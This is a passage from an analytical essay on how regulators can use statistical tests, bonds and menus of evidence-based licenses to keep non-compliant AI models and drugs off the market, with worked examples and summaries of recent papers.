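To apply the rule, the regulator needs a numerical requirement, since α is the pass rate of models that violate that requirement. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, point out that the main AI risk frameworks do not specify an acceptable failure rate. They propose that a public authority set one, as aviation standards do for flight controls, and that a statistical test then establish an upper bound on each system's true failure rate.

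Suppose a regulator requires an AI model to fail on fewer than 1% of a defined set of tasks. Applying costs $10 million and approval is worth $10 billion (both figures are invented), so α can be at most 0.1%. Under the usual 5% test, a developer with a non-compliant model would receive $500 million on average for the $10 million it spent on applying.

The regulator could keep the 5% test and raise the fee to $500 million, but compliant developers would pay that too. A bond falls mainly on the models that fail. The developer deposits an amount B, gets it back if the model passes and forfeits it otherwise. A developer with a non-compliant model then expects

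αR − C − (1 − α)B

This is zero or less when

α ≤ (C + B)/(R + B)

With a bond of $500 million, the limit is 510/10,500, or about 4.9%. If a compliant model passes 80% of the time, its developer forfeits the bond one time in five and loses $100 million on average, much less than a $500 million fee. Singh and colleagues mention a related design, in which the developer starts with a credit and the evidence determines a penalty.

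The alternative to a bond is a larger test. Let p₀ be the highest failure rate the regulator wants to exclude and p₁ the rate of a compliant model that should usually pass. The number of test items needed is approximately

n = [(z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_power√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where z_α and z_power are the points on a standard bell curve that match the chosen α and power. The formula comes from solving for n in the passing probability used by Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*.

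For p₀ = 1%, p₁ = 0.5% and 80% power (z_power = 0.84), the test needs about 5,400 items when α is 0.1% (z_α = 3.09) and about 2,000 when α is 4.9% (z_α = 1.66). An exact calculation gives about a tenth fewer items when α is 0.1%. The next table adds an intermediate case.

| False approval rate (α) | Bond needed | Test items needed | Average bond loss for the compliant developer |
|---|---|---|---|
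| 0.1% | None | 5,400 | None |
| 1% | $91 million | 3,400 | $18 million |
| 4.9% | $500 million | 2,000 | $100 million |

Using 2.7 times as many items makes the false approval rate almost 50 times lower. Even if experts charged $1,000 to write and mark each item, the extra 3,400 items would cost $3.4 million, compared with an average bond loss of $100 million. A regulator that can buy more independent test items at a reasonable price should usually do so before asking for a large bond. Bonds are more useful when each item is a long project or an expensive laboratory exercise, which makes a few thousand items impractical.

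Detecting a small difference between models takes many more test items than achieving a small α. To give a model with a 0.9% failure rate the same 80% chance of passing, the regulator would need about 150,000 items at α = 0.1% and 60,000 at α = 4.9%. A developer that wants to be sure of approval therefore has to build in a margin.

All these figures assume that a developer pays the full cost for each attempt. Cheap retries raise the developer's overall chance of passing, a problem discussed in the section on making sure the evidence describes the model that is sold.

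### When developers choose how much to test

In drug approval, the company decides how many patients to enroll, and an AI developer might similarly choose how much evidence to submit. Hossain and colleagues model this choice. The applicant knows how effective its product is, pays a fixed cost plus a cost per sample, and earns R if the product is approved. The regulator announces a threshold α and approves the product if results at least as good as those submitted would occur with probability at most α for a product no better than an existing baseline.

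How much data a developer chooses to submit depends on whether its product beats the baseline. If it does, more data make the product more likely to pass, so the developer adds samples until another one costs more than it brings in. The developer of an ineffective product submits the smallest sample allowed, because more data would make it less likely to pass. A regulator that lets developers choose the sample size therefore needs to set a minimum, which limits the role of luck and makes it more expensive to submit a product the developer knows is ineffective.

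Hossain and colleagues define the critical threshold as the value of α at which a developer whose product exactly matches the baseline is indifferent about applying. Such a product passes with probability α whatever the sample size, so its developer chooses the minimum sample. The critical threshold is therefore C/R, where C is the cost of the smallest permitted test. The two kinds of error behave differently above and below this threshold.

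| As α rises | Below the critical threshold | Above the critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False approvals | None | Rise |
| Effective products never submitted | Fall | None |
| Effective products submitted but refused | May rise or fall | Fall |
| All false refusals together | Fall | Fall |

Some of these errors may also stay constant over part of the range. Below the threshold of C/R, a stricter test brings no benefit in this model, because developers of ineffective products already stay out and the only effect is to lose more of the effective ones. The best α is therefore never below C/R, and it may be higher if the regulator accepts some false approvals in return for fewer false refusals.

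The effect in the third row of the table could easily mislead a regulator that looks only at its own records. In one example, the baseline is 50% effectiveness and most products are only slightly better. When the regulator relaxes a very strict test, developers of these products begin to apply, and many of them fail. The refusal rate among effective applicants goes up, even though a larger share of all effective products now reaches the market. To notice that second increase, the regulator would have to know about the products that nobody submitted.

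Hossain and colleagues then estimate the critical threshold for three classes of drug, using public figures.

| Class | Revenue if approved | Fixed cost, median and range | Cost per trial participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | $1.5–50 billion | $648 million ($150 million–1 billion) | About $130,000 |
| Heart disease | $1–10 billion, median $3.6 billion | $141 million ($74–183 million) | About $130,000 |
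| Vaccines | $6.9–36.9 billion | $886 million ($100 million–1 billion) | About $50,000 |

Hossain and colleagues find that the customary 5% is close to the critical threshold for a drug with roughly median revenue in each class. For a cancer drug that earns about $5 billion, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so the 5% test may keep effective drugs with that much revenue off the market. The problem is worse for cheap treatments and drugs for rare diseases, which have slimmer margins. They conclude that a government that wants lower drug prices should accept a higher α if it can't reduce the fixed costs.

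That conclusion depends on counting research and development as part of the entry cost. This makes sense for a company deciding whether to start developing a drug, but it overstates the deterrent for a company that has already developed one and found that it doesn't work. The cost and revenue ranges are also so wide that the match with 5% is only weak evidence for the model.

Hossain and colleagues consider the objection that a test lenient enough for drugs with small markets would attract ineffective drugs with large markets. They reply that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because doctors and later monitoring would expose it. This may not hold for AI. Customers might notice that a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they have little reason to stop buying a model because it discriminates against other people or helps a few users do something dangerous. A model that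 violates requirements against such behavior could be worth as much as a compliant one.

### Developers that are unsure or dislike risk

The rule αR ≤ C deters a developer that is certain its model is non-compliant, but it does much less to deter one that is merely pessimistic. In the invented AI example, with a $10 million entry cost, a $10 billion prize and α = 0.1%, suppose a developer thinks there is a 99% chance that its model is non-compliant. If the model turns out to comply, it passes 80% of the time. The developer's expected winnings are

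0.99 × 0.1% × $10 billion + 0.01 × 80% × $10 billion ≈ $90 million

It therefore expects a profit of $80 million from a model that it believes is almost certainly bad.

Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, calculate how much harm such applicants can do. They reason that a developer's decision to apply reveals something about its confidence, since a developer that was too pessimistic would expect to lose money. If all developers care only about average profit and all approved products earn the same, the share of approvals that are false is at most

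(αR/C) × (R − C)/(R − αR)

When α equals C/R, this limit is 100%, so the basic rule guarantees nothing about unsure developers. To keep false approvals below about 10% of all approvals in the AI example, α has to be about 0.01%, a tenth of the maximum for fully informed developers. The test would then need about 7,400 items instead of 5,400. Tetenov reaches a more lenient conclusion for unsure applicants, but he assumes that the regulator's losses grow with the size of the mistake, while Shi and colleagues count every false approval equally.

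A bond can also fail to make up for a lenient test when developers are unsure whether their models comply. Suppose every applicant is 99% sure that its model is non-compliant. With the 0.1% test and no bond, about 11% of approvals are false. With the 4.9% test and a $500 million bond, developers have almost the same expected profit, but about 86% of approvals are false. The bond offsets what developers gain from the easier test, but it doesn't help the test catch non-compliant models. If developers often misjudge their own models, the regulator needs a strict test whatever bond it collects.

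Most companies dislike risk, which helps the regulator. Shi and colleagues model this with a utility function in which each extra dollar matters less to a richer company. They calculate the highest possible share of false approvals when companies have $5 billion in wealth, trials cost $200 million, and an ineffective drug earns $800 million on average if approved.

| Chance that an ineffective drug passes | Prize for an effective drug | Company indifferent to risk | Slightly risk-averse | Highly risk-averse |
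|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0625% | $50 billion | 13.5% | 8.2% | 5.1% |
| 0.5% | $50 billion | 56% | 42.2% | 30.6% |
| 5% | $1 billion | 20% | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| 5% | $50 billion | 94% | 89.9% | 84.2% |

These are upper limits, and the true shares may be much lower. Risk aversion makes the most difference when the prize is large and the test is fairly strict. With a 5% test and a $50 billion prize, risk aversion hardly helps.

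A regulator can't count on risk aversion and relax the test, because it doesn't know how cautious each developer is. But Shi and colleagues show that if the regulator mistakes highly cautious companies for ones indifferent to risk, it may set a pass mark so strict that nobody gains from applying. Large bonds add to this danger, since a cautious developer with a good model may not want to stake $500 million on a test that the model fails one time in five.

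### Tests that make the same mistakes

The sample sizes above assume that each test item provides independent evidence, but items in AI tests often share weaknesses. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. If every item in a test uses the same style of wording, a model may do well on all of them and badly on the same requests phrased differently. Adding thousands of items in the same style would not reveal the problem.

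*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how much such overlap matters when a model must pass at least r of k tests before release. It represents overlap as a correlation between the tests' hidden scores for models of the same quality. In the main example, each test passes a flawed model 30% of the time and fails a good one 5% of the time. There are 100 flawed candidates for every good one, and the aim is for 99% of released models to be good.

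| Correlation between tests | Tests needed if a model must pass them all | Good models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

If the tests are independent, the pass mark can allow some failures. Requiring 15 passes out of 20 meets the target, and nearly every good model passes. If the tests have a correlation of 0.3, no rule with 40 tests or fewer meets the target. With 80 tests, the rule has to require a pass on every test, and 72% of good models fail.

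Pollanen's candidates are versions of a model inside a company, and they can't be deterred from applying because they don't choose whether to apply. A regulator that can deter bad applicants can use less accurate tests, because it only has to keep αR below C. The next table uses his figures for 20 tests and the hypothetical prize of $10 billion.

| Passes required out of 20 | Average winnings from a flawed model, independent tests | Average winnings, correlation 0.3 | Good models that pass, correlation 0.3 |
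|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Less than $1 | $9.4 million | 56% |
| 18 | $380 | $86 million | 87% |
| 16 | $56,000 | $290 million | 95% |

With an entry cost of $10 million, all three rules appear to deter developers from submitting flawed models, and by a huge margin, if the regulator assumes that test results are independent. At a correlation of 0.3, only the strictest rule deters them, and only narrowly. That rule still needs far fewer tests than the 74-test rule and passes almost twice as many good models.

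Even the strictest rule fails if developers know how well their models' flaws are hidden. The $9.4 million is an average over all flawed models, some of which are much harder to catch than others. In Pollanen's model, a flaw better hidden than about 98% of flaws has a 0.34% chance of passing all 20 tests, and that chance is worth $34 million to the developer. The deterrence condition applies to every non-compliant type, so the regulator has to set α for the flaws its tests are least likely to find.

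Correlation is hard to measure. Pollanen considers a company with 500 versions of a model, 490 of them flawed, and 12 tests that a version must pass. If the correlation is 0.2, the company can expect to release 0.4 flawed versions. If it is 0.4, the expected number is 4.3. To certify a 99% target directly from data, without assuming a correlation, the company might need to run the tests on more than 220,000 models already known to be flawed. Showing with 95% confidence that α is at most 0.1% is easier, but it still requires testing about 3,000 representative flawed models, all of which must fail. A regulator is unlikely to have that many, so it should use tests that differ in wording, format and source, and set the pass mark with a wide margin.

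Rules that let a model fail some tests are suitable only when all the tests measure the same requirement. If a model must meet separate standards for, say, accuracy and privacy, it needs to pass a test for each, as in the two-group design described earlier.

### Do high entry costs favor large companies?

The most common objection to this approach is that only large companies can afford it. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that making developers prove compliance may raise the cost of entry and strengthen well-resourced incumbents. A $10 million charge would keep out a company that expects to earn $8 million but barely affect one that expects $10 billion.

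The objection is correct about uniform charges, but deterrence doesn't require them because it depends on the ratio C/R. Suppose a small developer's model would earn $50 million if approved. At an entry cost of $10 million, α could be as high as 20%. If the regulator instead sets α at the 0.1% it needs for the $10 billion developer, the small developer may not apply. On a 1,500-item test, an α of 0.1% allows at most four failures, so a model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 13% of the time, and its developer would expect to lose about $3 million by applying. An α of 20% allows up to 11 failures, and the same model would pass 92% of the time.

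A uniform rule designed for an average developer therefore shuts out compliant developers with small markets, while those with large markets can still expect to profit from gambling on a pass. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) likewise finds that a single threshold for two types of applicant does much worse than the best achievable result.

One solution is to charge in proportion to the prize. With a 5% test, the necessary charge is $2.5 million for a $50 million market and $500 million for a $10 billion one. If the regulator doesn't know what a model is worth, it can cap what the developer earns from it and base the charge on that cap. The section on menus of licenses explains how to get developers to choose the right cap themselves.

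Governments could also pay for small developers' tests, but if applying is free, any developer with a non-compliant model gains by applying, however strict the test. A bond that is refunded only if the model passes solves this problem. With free testing, a $50 million prize and α = 5%, a bond of about $2.6 million is enough to deter non-compliant developers. A compliant developer whose model passes 80% of the time would lose about $0.5 million on average. It would still have to raise the $2.6 million in advance, which may be difficult for a start-up but is far easier than raising $10 million that it will never get back.

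A more lenient pass mark for small developers is harder to justify when the possible harm is severe. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's, and small developers may be less able to judge their own models in advance. When a requirement concerns dangerous capabilities, the regulator should hold every developer to the same strict test and help the smaller ones with subsidized testing and smaller bonds. The regulator can reasonably let α rise as the market gets smaller if the requirement concerns ordinary quality, where a false approval does limited damage.

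## Offering the developer a menu of licenses

A single fee and pass mark cannot suit every developer, and the regulator usually doesn't know how good a model is or how much it could earn. The regulator can instead publish several licenses and let each developer choose one before the test. Each license ties the developer's earnings to the test results, so the developer is betting on how its model will perform.

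In the medical chatbot example, the chatbot must get fewer than 10% of questions wrong. The entry cost C is $1 million, the prize R is $20 million and the test has 100 questions. Suppose a license pays $20 million for at most four wrong answers and nothing otherwise. A chatbot that errs on 3% of questions meets that limit 82% of the time, so the license is worth $16.4 million on average to its developer. A chatbot that errs on 10% meets it only 2.4% of the time, so the license is worth about $0.5 million on average, less than the entry cost. The regulator can't tell the two chatbots apart before the test, but only the first one's developer has a reason to buy the license.

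The developer has to choose a license before it sees the test results. A chatbot that errs on 10% of questions gets exactly ten wrong 13% of the time, so a license that pays $7.6 million for exactly ten wrong answers is a fair bet at a price of $1 million. If the regulator offered such a bet for every possible number of wrong answers, with payouts capped at $20 million, a developer that could choose after the test would collect at least $7.6 million whatever the result.

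Menus of this kind come from the theory of regulated monopolies. Suppose a government needs a service that one type of firm can supply for $60 million and another for $80 million, and can't tell which type it faces. To be sure of getting the service, it must offer $80 million, which gives a low-cost firm a $20 million profit. Economists call this profit an information rent, because the firm earns it only while the government doesn't know its costs. Baron and Myerson showed that the government can reduce the rent by buying less from firms that claim high costs, which makes the claim less attractive to a low-cost firm. An AI regulator doesn't need every type of developer to take part, so it can leave non-compliant developers with nothing.

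### Licenses as e-values

An e-value is a non-negative score e(Z) of the evidence whose average is at most 1 for every non-compliant type:

E_P[e(Z)] ≤ 1 for every non-compliant P

A high e-value is evidence of compliance because a non-compliant model rarely gets one. If a non-compliant model's e-value is at most 1 on average, it will reach 20 at most one time in 20.

Bates and colleagues prove that a menu meets the deterrence condition exactly when every license on it, divided by C, is an e-value. If a menu meets this condition, then E_P[π(Z)] ≤ C for every license π and every non-compliant P, so E_P[π(Z)/C] ≤ 1. Since license payments are never negative, π/C is an e-value. Conversely, multiplying an e-value by C gives a license that pays a non-compliant developer at most C on average.

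Regulators can therefore turn any e-value that statisticians have already worked out into a license. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, and so is the product of e-values from independent tests. A regulator that has checked two licenses separately can therefore offer a blend of them without checking the blend.

### Which menu is best

Bates and colleagues first ask which menus protect a regulator that has no idea how many applicants are non-compliant. They assume that society loses whenever a non-compliant product earns anything and gains, up to some limit, when a compliant one does. The worst case is a population of only non-compliant developers. Society's payoff is then zero if the menu deters them all and negative if it lets any of them profit. The menus with the best worst case are therefore exactly those that meet the deterrence condition.

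This result rules out bad menus but doesn't help much in choosing a good one. An empty menu also meets the deterrence condition, even though it keeps every compliant model off the market.

Their second theorem is more useful. Among menus that deter non-compliant developers, the largest one, which contains every license with an average payment of at most C to each non-compliant type, is best for any mix of developers. This requires the social benefit of a compliant product to rise linearly with what its developer may earn. Only compliant developers enter, and each picks the license with the highest expected earnings, which under this assumption also brings the highest expected social benefit. The assumption is plausible for a drug, whose sales roughly track the number of patients it helps. It is less plausible for an AI model that its developer gives away, or one that earns most from its least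 useful applications. Without the assumption, the largest menu still attracts the largest number of compliant developers and gives them the largest expected market.

The largest menu is infinite, but the regulator doesn't have to write it out. The developer has to find a license that is profitable for its own model and propose it, and the regulator checks that no non-compliant type could expect more than C from it. Singh and colleagues add that if any menu meets both the deterrence and participation conditions, the largest one does too.

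### The developer's best choice

Suppose there is a single non-compliant type, with probabilities p(z), and a compliant developer whose model has probabilities q(z). The developer wants the license with the highest average payment under q, subject to a cap of R on each payment and an average of at most C under p. Dividing every payment by R turns the license into a test that approves the model with probability φ(z), and the developer's problem becomes

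maximize E_Q[φ(Z)] subject to E_P[φ(Z)] ≤ C/R

This is the classical problem of finding the most powerful test with a false approval rate of C/R, which the Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 solves. The best choice φ* is 1 when the likelihood ratio q(z)/p(z) is above a threshold k and 0 when it is below, with k set so that the false approval rate is exactly C/R.

To see why, compare φ* with any other permitted φ. For every result z,

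(φ*(z) − φ(z))(q(z) − k p(z)) ≥ 0

because φ* takes its highest possible value where the second bracket is positive and its lowest where that bracket is negative. Adding up over all results gives

E_Q[φ*] − E_Q[φ] ≥ k(E_P[φ*] − E_P[φ]) ≥ 0

The last step holds because φ* uses the whole allowance of C/R and φ can't use more.

A developer who can choose any license that deters will therefore pick one that pays the full prize or nothing, except possibly for results exactly on the boundary. In the chatbot example, the best license pays $20 million for up to four wrong answers, $15.5 million for exactly five, and nothing for more. It is worth $17.9 million on average to the developer whose chatbot gets 3% of questions wrong. The same license is best for a chatbot that gets 1% or 8% wrong, because fewer wrong answers are always stronger evidence of compliance.

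For a requirement with one pass rate and a known prize, the infinite menu thus reduces to the single pass mark discussed in the previous section. A menu becomes useful when compliant developers differ in ways that change which test is best. They may have different strengths, so different kinds of result count in their favor, or their markets may differ in size.

### Letting developers reveal the size of their market

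A developer usually knows better than the regulator how much its model could earn. Bates and colleagues point out that with the largest menu, the regulator doesn't need to know this, because the developer will choose a test that fits the size of its market. If C is $1 million, a developer with a $20 million market picks a test with a 5% false approval rate, and one with a $200 million market picks a test with a 0.5% rate and a higher reward.

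The same idea works with a fixed test and a variable charge. Suppose every model takes a 5% test, and each developer chooses a cap K on its earnings and pays a non-refundable charge of 5% of K. A developer with a non-compliant model earns at most 5% of K on average, so after the charge it can't expect a profit at any cap. If a compliant model passes 80% of the time, each extra dollar of cap earns its developer 80 cents on average and costs 5 cents, until the cap reaches the size of the model's market. Raising the cap further would increase the charge but not the earnings.

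| Cap chosen by a developer with a $50 million market | Charge | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | $1.25 million | $18.75 million |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | $37.5 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $35 million |

A developer that is unsure of its market will choose a higher cap in case it needs one. With these figures, it raises the cap until the chance of needing more falls to about 6%. Deterrence still holds, because uncertainty about the market never makes a cap worth more than its face value.

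### Betting licenses

To use the largest menu, a developer has to design its own license, which is hard when the non-compliant set is complicated. Singh and colleagues offer a simpler family for requirements on an average, a kind of requirement whose non-compliant set is always convex. Let h(z) be the score of one test item and τ the average score that a compliant model must exceed. After n items the license is worth

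min{C × product of (1 + λᵢ(h(zᵢ) − τ)), R}

The license starts with a value of C. The developer chooses the stake λᵢ before item i and may change it as results come in. A score above τ raises the license's value in proportion to the stake, and a score below τ lowers it. The stake can't be negative or so large that the license's value could fall below zero.

For a non-compliant model, the average of h is at most τ, so each factor averages at most 1 whatever the stake. The expected value of the license therefore never exceeds C, and the cap can only lower it.

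Suppose the chatbot has to answer more than 90% of questions correctly and its true rate is 97%. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, so a right answer multiplies the license by 1 + 0.1λ and a wrong one by 1 − 0.9λ. Because the gains multiply, the natural measure of progress is the average logarithm of the factor:

0.97 ln(1 + 0.1λ) + 0.03 ln(1 − 0.9λ)

The logarithm of the license grows fastest on average when λ = (0.97 − 0.9)/(0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.78. Each right answer then raises the license by 7.8%, and each wrong one cuts it by 70%. The logarithm grows by an average of about 0.037 per item, so a thousandfold rise typically takes about 190 items, and reaching the chatbot's twentyfold prize takes about 82.

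If the true rate is exactly 90%, the average factor at this stake is 0.9 × 1.078 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1, so the expected gain is zero. But the license typically shrinks by about 5% per item, and only rare lucky runs keep the average at 1. The license grows very slowly for a compliant chatbot close to the limit. At a true rate of 92%, the best stake is 0.22, and a twentyfold rise takes nearly 1,300 items.

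The next table compares the betting license with the developer's best license from the largest menu, both for a test of 100 questions.

| Wrong answers | Betting license, λ = 0.78 | Best license |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | $20 million | $20 million |
| 4 | $10.7 million | $20 million |
| 5 | $3.0 million | $15.5 million |
| 6 | $0.8 million | $0 |
| 7 | $0.2 million | $0 |
| 8 or more | Less than $0.1 million | $0 |
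| **Average if the chatbot errs on 3%** | $15.1 million | $17.9 million |
| **Average if the chatbot errs on 10%** | $0.5 million | $1.0 million |

The betting license is worth less because the cap cuts off part of its value. With no wrong answers, it would be worth almost 1,800 times C, but the developer can collect only 20 times C. A developer that cares only about average earnings would do slightly better with a constant stake of about 0.64, averaging $15.7 million. The main advantage of the betting license, discussed in the section on testing in stages, is that evidence can accumulate while the developer remains free to stop.

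Singh and colleagues prove that betting licenses satisfy the participation condition once the test is long enough, but the length their proof requires depends on the developer's type and keeps growing as the type approaches the limit. When scores have a maximum, as pass rates do, a simpler argument shows that the condition holds for a test of any length. A developer can choose a stake λ so small that the license's value could never reach the cap. The expected value is then C(1 + λ(q − τ))ⁿ, where q is the model's true average score. This exceeds C whenever q is above τ, though the profit may be tiny.

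### An experiment with birds and backgrounds

Singh and colleagues also test a license based on likelihood ratios. The developer declares a type Q̃, and the license multiplies C by Q̃(z)/P*(z) for each result z, up to the cap. P* is the non-compliant distribution that most resembles the developer's true type, so the formula depends on information the regulator doesn't have.

Their experiment uses Waterbirds, a standard set of images made by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water, so a model can do well by using the background. The non-compliant developer uses ordinary training, which encourages this shortcut. The compliant developer uses Group-DRO, which concentrates on the group with the worst results. The entry cost is 15 and the cap is 250, in arbitrary units.

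Because the regulator doesn't know the developer's type, it uses the first 300 samples to estimate P*. After that, the compliant developer's license rises in value to 250, while the noncompliant developer never earns back the 15 it paid. Almost all of the difference comes from hard images, such as waterbirds on land.

This test favors the method. The non-compliant set consists of mixtures of the ordinary model and random guessing, so the regulator already has the exact model it wants to exclude. Another model that relied on backgrounds differently could fall outside the set and count as compliant. Deterrence is also only approximate, because an estimate from 300 samples is imperfect.

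The regulator could avoid the estimate by choosing P* as the non-compliant distribution closest to the *declared* type in Kullback–Leibler divergence, E_Q̃[ln(Q̃(Z)/P(Z))]. If the non-compliant set is convex, moving from P* toward any other non-compliant P can't reduce this divergence, which implies that E_P[Q̃(Z)/P*(Z)] ≤ 1 for every non-compliant P. The ratio is therefore an e-value whatever the developer declares, so a false declaration can't make a non-compliant model profitable.

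### An experiment with approval rates

In a second experiment, Singh and colleagues require the gap between two groups' approval rates to be below 60 percentage points, without listing the unfair distributions. They use a betting license based on the substitute described earlier, the average difference between paired decisions. The limit is very lenient, since one group's approval rate is 10% and a model can comply even if the other's is as high as 69%.

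The simulated gaps are 0.4 and 0.6 in the main text but 0.3 and 0.6 in the appendix. Developers with a gap of 0.5 stay out, and they are labeled non-compliant in the main text but compliant in the appendix. The appendix label is correct because 0.5 is below the limit of 0.6.

The appendix attributes these developers' absence to a substitute of at least 0.6, but this explanation is doubtful. If the paired decisions are independent, the substitute equals 0.18 plus 0.8 times the gap, which is 0.58 at a gap of 0.5 and still within the limit. Slow growth is the likelier cause. At the best stake, the license typically takes about 840 pairs of decisions to double when the gap is 0.5, but only about 94 when it is 0.45. This would fit the finding that developers take part once the gap is down to 0.45.

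### Getting developers to report their true accuracy

A regulator can keep non-compliant developers out even if compliant developers misreport how good their models are. It might still want an honest figure, for instance to publish it or to decide how closely to monitor the model. *Truthful and Admissible Principal—Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that likelihood-ratio licenses reward developers for exaggerating.

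In his main example, a test result follows a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, and a compliant product has μ above zero. If the developer reports an average of m and the regulator knows σ, the expected value of the likelihood ratio is exp(mμ/σ²). This value grows without limit as m increases, so every compliant developer gains by claiming a higher average. If the developer also reports σ, it can profit by understating σ. For example, if a product has no effect and a true σ of 1, a developer that claims an average of 1 and a σ of 0.8 expects to get back 55% more than its entry cost.

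The quantity σ is a nuisance parameter: it doesn't affect whether the product complies, but it changes how the results behave. Ramdas constructs a license that a developer can use without knowing it:

C × [1 + η(K(x − m) − K(x))]

Here K is a bell-shaped bump centered at zero and η is a number between 0 and 1. The license pays more when the result x lands near the reported value m and less when it lands near zero. For any σ, the average payment is highest when m equals the true μ. A developer whose product has no benefit loses money on average. An honest developer's expected profit is small, about 8% of its entry cost when μ, σ and the width of the bump are all 1 and η is 0.5. Ramdas therefore blends this license with one whose payment does not depend on the report and grows as evidence accumulates, which raises the payment without changing the best report.

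Getting a developer to reveal its model's pass rate is harder. Ramdas considers only admissible licenses, meaning those where the regulator can't raise the payment for any result without lowering the payment for another or losing deterrence. For a single score x between 0 and 1 and a limit of τ, these licenses pay C(1 + λ(x − τ)), the same form as a one-item betting license. Every compliant developer prefers the largest λ, whether its model is right 91% or 99% of the time, so the regulator learns from its choice only that it expects to comply. With two independent scores, an admissible license can make reporting the true rate the developer's single best option.

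The incentive to be honest is very small, though. With a limit of 90%, an entry cost of $1 million and a test of two questions, a developer whose model is right 97% of the time gains at most about $77,000 by reporting 97%. Reporting 100% instead reduces that gain by less than $9. Multiplying the license over many pairs of questions strengthens the incentive, but the guarantee assumes that the developer can collect the full payment, which a limited market may prevent.

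Ramdas also proves a limit that applies to requirements on average harm. Suppose a model complies if its average net benefit is above zero, and one bad output can do unlimited damage. Now give any compliant model a one-in-a-million chance per item of causing a loss so large that its average falls below zero. A test of 1,000 items misses this flaw 99.9% of the time. Any license that deters the flawed model can therefore pay the original one at most about 0.1% more than C on average, and this margin shrinks to zero as the flaw gets rarer. A regulator has to limit how much harm one item can contribute to the score, for example by counting serious failures instead of adding up the harm they cause.

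### Menus of tests and fees

A menu can also consist of pass-or-fail tests, which are closer to what regulators already do. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* studies developers that are unsure whether their models comply, though some are more confident than others. Each option on the menu combines a pass mark, a reward and a fee. A confident developer pays a high fee for a lenient test, and a less confident one pays a lower fee for a strict test.

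In an invented example, approval is worth $100 million. The lenient test costs $38 million and passes 5% of non-compliant models and 80% of compliant ones. The strict test costs $20 million and passes 1% of non-compliant models and 56% of compliant ones.

| Developer's estimate that its model is non-compliant | Expected profit, lenient test | Expected profit, strict test |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $34.5 million | $30.5 million |
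| 50% | $4.5 million | $8.5 million |
| 100% | −$33 million | −$19 million |

The first developer chooses the lenient test, the second chooses the strict one and the third stays out. If the doubtful developers took the lenient test, about 6% of their approved models would be non-compliant, compared with under 2% if they took the strict test. The confident developers' models pass more often than they would if everyone took the strict test.

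An option's expected profit is a straight line when plotted against the developer's doubt, and each developer picks the option whose line is highest at its own level of doubt. The resulting profit curve is convex and slopes downward. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests* proves that every curve of this shape that never falls below zero corresponds to a menu that sorts developers correctly, and that every such menu comes from one of these curves. With the right curve, the regulator makes as few errors as if it knew each developer's estimate.

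Sorting developers can also cost the regulator almost nothing. In the example, the confident developer makes $4 million more with the lenient test than with the strict one, so the regulator could raise the lenient test's fee to just under $42 million and the developer would still choose it. In classical regulation, sorting firms usually costs the regulator money. Here a good developer gains mainly from a better chance of approval, which also helps the regulator.

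The result depends on developers' estimates being right. A developer that wrongly trusts its model will choose the lenient test, so its mistakes are more likely to go undetected. When a mistake could cause severe harm, the regulator should keep even its most lenient test strict.

Fryer proposes menus for AI regulation more broadly, letting companies choose between regulatory tracks designed so that safe and risky companies choose differently. He criticizes uniform rules such as Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in hiring. He says the legal risk has led companies he works with to drop hiring algorithms that were more meritocratic than human judgment, though an account from his own work can't establish the law's overall effect.

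One version of the menu offers an audit track and a liability track. On the audit track, a company opens its systems to a certified auditor and gets lighter compliance duties. On the liability track, it discloses nothing and pays for all the harm it causes. Suppose an audit costs a company $2 million, plus another $100 million if the auditor finds a hidden violation, which happens to 60% of risky companies and 1% of safe ones. Suppose also that risky companies have a 40% chance of causing $100 million in damage and safe ones have a 5% chance.

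| | Expected cost, audit track | Expected cost, liability track |
|---|---|---|
| Safe company | $3 million | $5 million |
| Risky company | $62 million | $40 million |

Each type picks a different track, so the regulator learns which is which. But risky companies stay in the market if they expect to earn more than $40 million, so the tracks may not deter any companies. Sorting can also fail when companies can't pay. A company with only $10 million in assets can lose no more than that, which cuts the expected cost of the liability track to $4 million if it is risky and $0.5 million if it is safe. Both types then choose liability, so the regulator can't tell them apart.

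### Regulators seldom tie earnings to evidence

Regulators hardly ever issue licenses that pay according to the evidence, which is the obvious objection to them. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that the FDA does not cap drug companies' prices or profits. An AI regulator would also struggle to measure what one model earns, since a developer can bundle it with other products or give it away to gain users.

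Bates and colleagues reply that the cap rarely needs to affect good products, because e-values grow exponentially with the amount of evidence. In their simulation of a drug with an average effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, the e-value typically reaches 50 after about 200 patients, which is enough to permit earnings of 50 times the entry cost. The Neyman–Pearson result supports them, since developers would mostly choose all-or-nothing licenses anyway. A regulator that only approves or refuses therefore loses little, as long as it knows R well enough to set α at or below C/R.

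The loss is greater when the regulator doesn't know R. Without an enforceable cap, a developer with a $10 billion market could claim that its market is $50 million and pay the smaller charge. A royalty on sales can't replace the charge, because a developer whose model fails has no sales and would pay nothing for taking the gamble. The regulator could instead cap something easier to observe, such as the number of users or paid requests, or it could set the charge for the largest plausible market and refund most of it to developers whose models pass.

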